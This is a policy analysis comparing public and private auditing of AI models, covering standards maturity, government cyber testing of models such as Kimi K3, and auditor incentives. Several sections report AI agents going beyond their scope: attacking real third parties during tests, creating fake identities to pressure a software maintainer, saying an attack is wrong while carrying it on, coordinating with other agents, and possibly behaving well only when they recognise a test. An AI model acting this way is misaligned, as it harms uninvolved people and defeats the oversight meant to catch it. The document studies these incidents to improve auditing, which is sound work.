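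| Kind of AI audit | Main considerations | Suitable auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Established methods, little dangerous information | Private, under public oversight |
| Security | Established methods, but some findings would help attackers | Mostly private, under public oversight |
| Simple benchmarks | Standardised tasks, black-box access | Private, under public oversight |
| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks | No standard method, rare skills, dangerous results | Public body or publicly appointed auditor |
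| Effects on users and society | No standard method | On the logic of the first step, an auditor the company doesn't choose |

Some audits fit the scheme badly. An expert who spends a month questioning a model about nerve agents may have only black-box access, which Stein and colleagues generally associate with private auditors. But the expert's findings could be as dangerous as anything a white-box test reveals. The danger of the results would be a better basis for choosing the auditor here than the level of access.

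The paper has two versions, a preprint and an October 2024 conference paper. The preprint's abstract mostly refers to "evaluations" and to the capacity of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies set up by some countries to test AI, while the conference abstract refers to "audits" and to public bodies in general. Both draw on nine regimes and make the same recommendations. One heading in the preprint assigns "gray- and black-box" tests to public bodies, but this is evidently an error, because the text below it and both abstracts assign them grey-box and white-box tests.

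*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) has since summarized the recommendations as favoring private audits where risk and sensitivity are low and many audits are needed. A government could apply these criteria without asking whether standards were mature.

### Uncertainty measured by standards

The first step of the procedure has two separate questions, whether people understand the risks and whether they have a standard test. Readers can't use the ratings to answer them separately, because Stein and colleagues measured uncertainty about the risks by counting standards.

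The page count can also be misleading. Aviation has about 3,450 pages of ISO standards, with only 28 standards in development against 338 existing ones, a ratio of 8%. Nuclear cybersecurity has about 2,150 pages and a ratio of 23%. Both industries rate medium because they have more than 2,000 pages. A reader might take the rating to mean that aviation's standards are only moderately mature, when it reflects the number of pages.

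Even a high share of standards in development needn't mean that experts are unsure, because committees also revise standards already in use. For example, ISO lists a draft on measuring the performance of several kinds of AI system alongside an existing standard that covers only classification (sorting items into categories). The draft counts as unfinished work, although the field has had a standard on part of the subject for some time.

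The share of standards still in development comes closer than length to measuring whether they are finished. It averages 25% across the three industries with heavy public auditing that have figures, and 26% across telecoms, accounting, defence contractors and the power grid. On these numbers, public bodies don't audit more where a larger part of the standards is unfinished.

Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity therefore have both heavy public auditing and large, mostly finished collections of standards. A page count can't establish that these standards are fully mature, but the two industries suggest that public auditing doesn't simply end when standards become available.

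The comparison is less informative about what to do before standards exist. No established industry in the study has a ratio above 43%, so none resembles AI today. For AI, Stein and colleagues used 12 requests for standards then under discussion in Europe instead of page counts. They also used other evidence for finance and online platforms.

### Other explanations for public auditing

Public bodies may stay involved because failures would hurt many people, or because companies' claims are hard to check. A rough test is to compare each rating's average across the four industries where public bodies take part in every step with its average across the other five.

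| Condition | Four industries with most public auditing | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Verification cost | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Risk uncertainty | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Market concentration | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Possible harm | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Specialised skills | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Sensitive information | 2.25 | 2.6 |

Verification cost separates the two groups of industries slightly better than risk uncertainty does, but some of the ratings don't follow the stated cut-offs. Telecoms has about 5,000 relevant pages of standards, so it should have been rated medium for uncertainty. Correcting this raises the average uncertainty rating for the other five industries from 1.2 to 1.4, so uncertainty separates the groups less well.

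Possible harm predicts public auditing less well than one might expect. Life sciences is rated high, but the emergency that Stein and colleagues chose for it is an accident with dangerous goods, which has little to do with most medical devices. The register lists that accident with a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%, which should count as low. After that correction, the averages for harm are 1.75 and 1.6, so harm alone hardly distinguishes the two groups. After both corrections, the four industries with the most public auditing still have the four highest total scores.

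A serious failure at a nuclear plant or in the power grid could be catastrophic. Both industries also have highly sensitive information, and their auditors draw on the same family of cybersecurity standards. Yet public officials take part in every step of nuclear audits and leave much of the grid's auditing to others. Danger alone can't explain this difference. Verification cost might, since it is rated medium for nuclear plants and low for the grid, but Stein and colleagues put question marks beside part of the evidence for both ratings.

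Public attention might also explain which industries governments audit. A search on the cybersecurity of nuclear plants returned 43 million news results, compared with 50,000 for the power grid. The gap is so large that the exact search words may account for some of it. But if governments choose what to audit based on news coverage, they could miss dangers that get less of it.

The ratings for information sensitivity show the opposite of what the argument from secrecy predicts. Telecoms rates high even though private laboratories do most of the testing. Its rating is based on export controls on the technology, but elsewhere in the paper Stein and colleagues describe the information in radio-device audits as less sensitive. The rating can't test the argument because it combines different reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a circuit design and withholding a dangerous test result.

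Public auditing probably depends on several conditions acting together. It seems most likely where failures could do serious harm and outsiders can't easily check whether a product is safe. Nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and life sciences have the highest combined ratings for harm and difficulty of verification, though life sciences only ties with the power grid after the correction. Online platforms are an exception, with heavy public involvement despite low harm.

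If that reading is right, mature standards would end public auditing only where they also made audits easy to verify. The radio standard does this, because a laboratory can measure a transmitter's power with ordinary equipment. Aviation standards specify in detail what an aircraft must do, but someone still has to test the aircraft. A mature standard for finding a language model's hidden abilities might likewise require that a team of specialists get full access for a month. Competent teams might then agree on the verdict, but checking a developer's claim would still take a lot of work.

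High verification costs could also be partly a result of public auditing. Stein and colleagues based these costs on the industries' audit rules, and officials with strong legal powers may write more invasive tests than a private auditor would. Political history matters too, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. An agency may keep a job because it already employs the experts, long after the original reason for giving it the job has gone.

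### How the inputs for AI have changed since 2024

In 2024, advanced AI's average could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is below the average for the power grid, where public bodies do little auditing, and the high end is above the average for nuclear cybersecurity. The recommendation that public bodies should audit for critical risks therefore depends on AI's average being near the high end, which Stein and colleagues treated as an assumption that policymakers could reject.

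The input on harm has changed most. The 2023 risk register listed no AI emergency. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, Jarvis (2026) said that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate government register of AI risks includes loss of control. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that can also make emergencies more likely or worse. The study's method can't easily rate a chronic risk, because such a risk isn't a single event with an estimated likelihood and impact.

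A new edition in July 2026 added seven risks, including a range of cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) links the update partly to AI, which is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. In October, the UK's AI minister, Narayan, announced plans for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act on their own (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said the country must prepare for agents that act beyond their instructions.

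By then, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, so such incidents were no longer hypothetical. All this makes a low rating for harm hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. If harm is rated high and every other rating stays at its minimum, AI's average rises from 1.7 to 2.0, the same as online platforms'.

The standards have changed too. The European committee whose 12 requests supported the 2024 rating has since published the first of its high-risk standards. By July 2026, ISO and IEC's AI committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, so more than half of its work was still unfinished. At 25 pages each, the length Stein and colleagues assumed for telecoms, the 44 published standards would total 1,100 pages. AI would then rate medium for uncertainty, the same as aviation.

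If the committee finished all 48 drafts and started no others, the total would pass 2,000 pages, so AI would still rate medium. A regulator who used this measure to decide when to hand over auditing would see no difference between a field missing half its standards and one with all of them complete.

The 2024 rating of low or high for sensitive information reflected how few laws then limited the sharing of information about AI. California has since exempted incident reports from public-records requests. This supports a higher rating, although the information in a simple benchmark is no more sensitive than before.

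The high rating for market concentration assumed that two companies each had 25% of the market and four others each had 12.5%, which gives an index of 1,875. These shares may have changed since, but the rating would stay high unless concentration fell to the level of a market with at least ten equal companies. The number of developers is therefore a more stable reason to expect a public body to cope with the workload than the number of standards is to expect it to stop auditing.

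### Comparing auditors by their results

The nine cases don't show that the industries chose their auditors well. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits, but didn't measure how many unsafe products each auditor approved or how many safe ones it delayed. They also derived their three steps from the same cases the steps are supposed to explain. They recommend further research on whether the design of an audit regime affects how well it works.

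A better test would follow an industry through a change of auditor while its standards stayed the same. Suppose an agency lets private auditors approve heart monitors but continues to approve insulin pumps itself. Before the change, 4 in every 1,000 approved devices of each type turn out to be faulty. Afterwards, the figure is 9 for the monitors and 6 for the pumps. The rate for pumps rose by 2 even though the agency still approved them, so the switch to private auditors probably accounts for about 3 of the 5 extra faulty monitors per 1,000.

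If the agency handed over the easiest products first, private auditors would look better than they were. Choosing the products at random would prevent this. The same outside investigators should also count the faults in both groups, because an auditor that looks less carefully after approval will find fewer of its own mistakes. Researchers could then study the opposite case, in which a new standard takes effect but the auditor stays the same.

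AI regulators can't wait for enough disasters to compare public and private auditors. They could give public and private teams models with planted weaknesses, and have half of each group follow a written test method. If private teams missed more weaknesses than public teams only when they had no written method, that would support handing audits over to private auditors once a good standard existed. If private teams missed more even with the method, the regulator would need another reason to hand over, such as cost. If the two groups did equally well without a method, the case for waiting for a standard before handing over would be much weaker.

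Regulators would also need records from real audits, where nobody has planted the weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund studies of how good audits and auditors are, and to publish the results. Those records would be most useful if they included who chose the auditor, what method the auditor used, and what later turned out to be wrong with the model.

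## Whether testers can judge a model without a standard: the record of government testing

The British and American governments have both tested AI models without an agreed standard to test against. By February 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, was testing models before their release. It has since published many of its results, as has its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

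### How two governments judged Kimi K3

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company had released it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

Testers first need a threat model. Here they considered two ways a hacker might use an AI model: to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and to take over a company's network after gaining initial access.

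The testers then needed tasks that resembled the threat. For software flaws, they used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It gives credit for each stage of an attack, up to running any code the attacker chooses. For networks, they used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which experts had laid out a 32-step attack.

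A score is hard to interpret on its own, so the testers compared Kimi K3 with other models and with people. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the attack on the simulated company, it got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

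The testers also scored models on a common scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). Kimi K3's score is less certain than other models' because the testers calculated it from ExploitBench alone.

The last step is to judge how far the results carry over to real use. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated company had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route built in by its designers.

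This verdict is useful, and the testers reached it within a week of Kimi K3's release. It ranks the model and describes what it can do, but it doesn't establish whether the model is too dangerous, because no one had decided how much danger to accept.

### Where the method can go wrong

A threat model can leave out an important danger. Testers who imagine a criminal asking for help will learn how well a model follows a criminal's instructions, but they may not check what it does when nobody has told it to attack anyone. This omission caused trouble for UK AISI within days of the Kimi K3 report.

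The tasks can also give misleading results. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an answer through a loophole gets credit for a skill it may not have. Scores also depend on how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model is allowed to read and write. The testers let Kimi K3 use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at the network attack. UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Two testers who set different limits could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

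Comparisons based on few attempts are less certain than they look. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The Kimi K3 comparison also didn't measure how easily people could use each model's abilities. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A reader who saw only the ranking might think Kimi K3 was less dangerous, although criminals could use its abilities more freely.

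The judgement about real use depends mostly on expert opinion. UK AISI and CAISI could list the ways in which their simulated company was easier to attack than a real one, but they didn't estimate how much each of them helped the model. American officials are now working on a related problem, how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft of guidance, dated 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the US government now uses for advanced AI.)

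### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found that an AI agent supposed to be attacking a simulated network had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

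UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

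The testers had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, to find out how much a capable attacker could achieve. Both were common practice. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

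UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Without a standard, a team's informal judgement can stay in place until something goes wrong. A rule with a review date would have made someone reconsider it.

A private tester might not have done better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained access to real outside systems, all in tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

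The July incident also supports the argument that public bodies should audit to learn what a standard should contain. UK AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for the same kind of problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asks organisations, for example, to verify that their containment works before they restart an agent and to notify the government of incidents. These lessons could become a standard for running a test safely, but they don't help with deciding which models pass.

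### What the model said and what it did

UK AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Long-running agents keep a written summary of their earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it directly about its target.

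After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

Two auditors could easily have reached opposite verdicts on Mythos 5. One who asked it about right and wrong would have been reassured, while one who gave it a long and frustrating task would have seen it attack. If a standard had required only the questions, both auditors would have reached the same wrong verdict.

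### When models suspect a test

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this behaviour was. In each, a model had a permitted target, a record of failed attempts to break into it, and an opportunity to attack an uninvolved third party instead. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its software tools were fake.

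| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Wrote that its tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
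| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

A model's suspicions can distort these numbers in either direction, however precise they look. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, so the test would exaggerate the danger. The test of GPT-6 Astra could have exaggerated the danger in this way. A model that realises its behaviour is being tested may hold back, which would make it look safer than it is.

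The second possibility makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models have improved. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it was in a behaviour test. The company's newer models did so far more often, and they rarely or never attacked. They may be better behaved, or just better at spotting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better behaviour. An auditor who certified Opus 5.5 because of its 0% attack rate might therefore be approving a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

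More realistic tests would help, but models are good at identifying the environment they are in. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide whose environment it was. The agent named the institute and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 wrote much the same about a real person. It would lead to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, so adopting it is a decision about risk as well as a technical one. The researchers could see these suspicions only because they had access to the models' full reasoning. A tester with black-box access would have had the attack rates and little to explain them.

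### Classified tests in the United States

CAISI, the American centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing results. In May 2026, the government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

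President Trump then gave the security agencies the lead role in cyber testing. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

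Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence or permission to release a model. The Congressional Research Service points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the threshold is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problems.

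In practice, companies might find it difficult to refuse the new reviews. Semafor, which described them as "nominally voluntary", reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to users the government approved. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies may cooperate because they expect worse treatment if they don't.

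The White House said it had completed the testing framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about it, as Hale (2026) describes in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

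In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Senator Ted Budd urged the administration to allow publication in a letter released by his office (2026). The Kimi K3 report appeared about three weeks later, so the pause was not complete, though that report mainly concerned a Chinese company's model.

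The centre has since become CAISSI, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. Much of its recent public output is guidance on how to test, such as the draft on uplift. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also launched a separate platform in July that grades models on exclusive data. Such data should make it harder for a model to score well from memory.

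### One agency as standard-setter and verifier

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch errors. The order also gives the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security the job of developing the benchmark, but both are part of the government, and the NSA's director makes the final decision.

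The FCC also writes and enforces the limit for radio transmitters, but it publishes both the limit and the test method, so a manufacturer who disagrees with a measurement can pay another laboratory to repeat it. Without a published limit and method, a developer that disagrees with the NSA can't do the same, and the order only provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate".

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. As with other dangerous tests, a leak could help attackers and spoil the benchmark. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which abilities do and don't worry the NSA.

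These reasons apply to the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but not to the rules on how long a review lasts, what protects a company's confidential information, or how a company can contest a decision. The order requires the benchmarking to be classified but does not require this of the voluntary framework. Publishing the framework's procedures would let outsiders judge whether the process was fair without revealing how to attack a network.

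The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure premises and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, since a second team could find a broken task or a faulty score. But the centres get contracts from the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from above.

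An error matters less while being covered leads only to a request for 30 days' access. If Congress or the president later used the same threshold to block releases, a secret test with no outside check would be much harder to defend.

### Legal powers in Europe, pass marks in China

The EU's testers can compel companies to cooperate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, those serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts can trigger an investigation by formally alerting the AI Office to a dangerous model.

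A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to test a model before its release, and it doesn't specify what test result would make a risk unacceptable. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the system works.

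China, by contrast, has pass marks. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published guidance on how to do the assessment. The company, or an assessor it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

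This guidance became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, about 20 months after the guidance appeared. It is the clearest case so far of a government moving from supervised testing to a written standard for AI models. The process was quick partly because most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, including banned political content, and the state had already decided what to ban. Assessors can test for these risks by counting unacceptable answers, but they would have learned little from such a count about whether Mythos 5 would attack a stranger's software project.

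### Whether two testers would agree

There seems to be no published case of two public bodies testing the same model separately and then comparing their verdicts. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, as they had tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A joint report does not show that each team would have reached the same conclusion alone. An international network of government testers is still discussing best practice and open questions in measurement.

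UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed what Mythos 5 had done in the July incident, which comes closer to a second opinion. However, they discussed their findings as they worked, and Anthropic was studying its own product. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

The British and American teams could get better evidence with little effort. Before their next joint report, each could run the tests and write down a verdict without seeing the other's. If the verdicts differed, the reasons would show what a standard most needs to specify, whether that was the budget, the choice of tasks or the way of reading the results.

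### Whether the verdicts foresaw later incidents

Government testers noticed that models were getting better at hacking. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made significant progress on simulated multi-step attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one. By summer, AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems.

However, those reports measured what a model could do when told to attack, and the agents in July attacked people whom nobody had named as targets. UK AISI writes that the agents' conduct was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". In March it had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the isolated environments in which they run, but the agents in July used the internet connection that the testers had given them, and none tried to break out.

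Testers have since made more specific findings. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked uninvolved third parties in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If such simulations predict real conduct, Astra should also cause more incidents than GPT-5.6 Sol over a similar amount of comparable work. To check that, researchers would need to know how many incidents each model had caused, how much it had been used, and for what. Developers hold most of this information.

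## Whether public or private auditors have the better incentives, staff and access

Without an agreed standard to check an auditor's decisions against, readers of an audit have to trust that the auditor wants to find the truth, has staff who can find it, and sees enough of the evidence. Supporters of public auditing tend to stress incentives and supporters of private auditing tend to stress staff, but the record is more mixed than either side suggests.

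### Private auditors and the companies they depend on

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested the effect of changing this arrangement. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes.

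The 240 plants in the comparison group carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then rechecked a random selection of the reports. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

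Auditors in Gujarat had a numerical limit and an instrument for measuring against it, neither of which exists for AI, and they still passed plants that should have failed. So even with a mature standard, letting companies choose and pay their auditors is safe only if someone uses the standard to check the auditors' work.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether government should do the auditing, because private auditors did the work in both groups. It also can't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced most of them together. Rechecks would also be harder for AI. A second inspector can put another probe in the chimney, but a second team that gets a worse result from a language model may have just written better prompts. A regulator that oversees hundreds of plants can also assign auditors at random more easily than one that oversees five developers and has only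 a handful of qualified auditors, some of whom have already worked for those developers.

An AI evaluator can also depend on a company without taking a fee. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members of the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

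The credits probably compromised the inquiry less than its other terms did. METR used them all on the investigation, so it made no profit from them. But OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. None of the questions covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general account of the terms. METR's private report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such excerpts in the public one.

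METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, which were unfavourable to OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Still, an evaluator that needs another invitation has a reason to be careful about what it writes. A legal right to investigate would remove that reason, but paying the evaluator from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would not.

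Companies can cause similar problems by controlling what an auditor publishes. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite conflicting accounts of a consultant's audit for HireVue, a hiring software company. They compare audit systems in several industries and conclude that requiring audits won't make companies accountable unless the rules also settle who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and what gets published.

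### Conflicts of interest inside government

Public auditors don't depend on a developer for their next contract or invitation, but they have their own conflicts of interest. Stein and colleagues mention political interference, corruption and officials' hopes of a later job at a company they audit.

In a clear case of political pressure, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with UK AISI before release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

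Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that the companies did not object, and adds that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The US administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

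A government has a fair reason to repair its own systems before others see a model that can find vulnerabilities in them. But with this request, one government also discouraged another, for about two weeks, from looking for dangers before a model's release. It didn't need to issue an order, because the British tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

Agencies may also want to use the models they test. In May 2026, some US officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times. The June executive order then provided for such access on a voluntary basis, as the British defence think tank RUSI points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

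This problem is especially serious at the NSA, which both selects models for review and gathers foreign intelligence. If a model is very good at breaking into networks, the agency has to assess the danger but might also want to use the model itself. It could therefore be slow to publish what it finds, or to press the developer to remove the ability. No public evidence shows that this has affected a verdict, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the testing framework is secret.

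Control over testing can become control over the market. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor reported that companies that officials hadn't briefed on the framework might stay out because they knew too little about it. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

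Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Representative Lori Trahan wants to move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This would separate the people who test models from those who use them for spying, but it would do less to limit pressure from the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise and left them more open to partisan influence.

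Public auditors can also miss something important when nobody is pressuring them. NIST had tested face recognition software regularly for years, and had the software and staff to measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups. But it began to do so only after outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades, according to Raji and colleagues. Some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

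Private auditors are therefore most likely to err by being too lenient with the developers they rely on, and public auditors by serving the government in power or keeping to familiar questions. A country that has both is less vulnerable to these failings, provided that neither can stop the other from publishing.

### How many auditors AI would need

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body could need hundreds of staff. They divided the number of audit staff at US regulators by the US revenue of the industry each one oversees, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation, for example, has 1,822 auditors and $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 auditors per billion dollars, which implies roughly 720 for AI.

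| Industry | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

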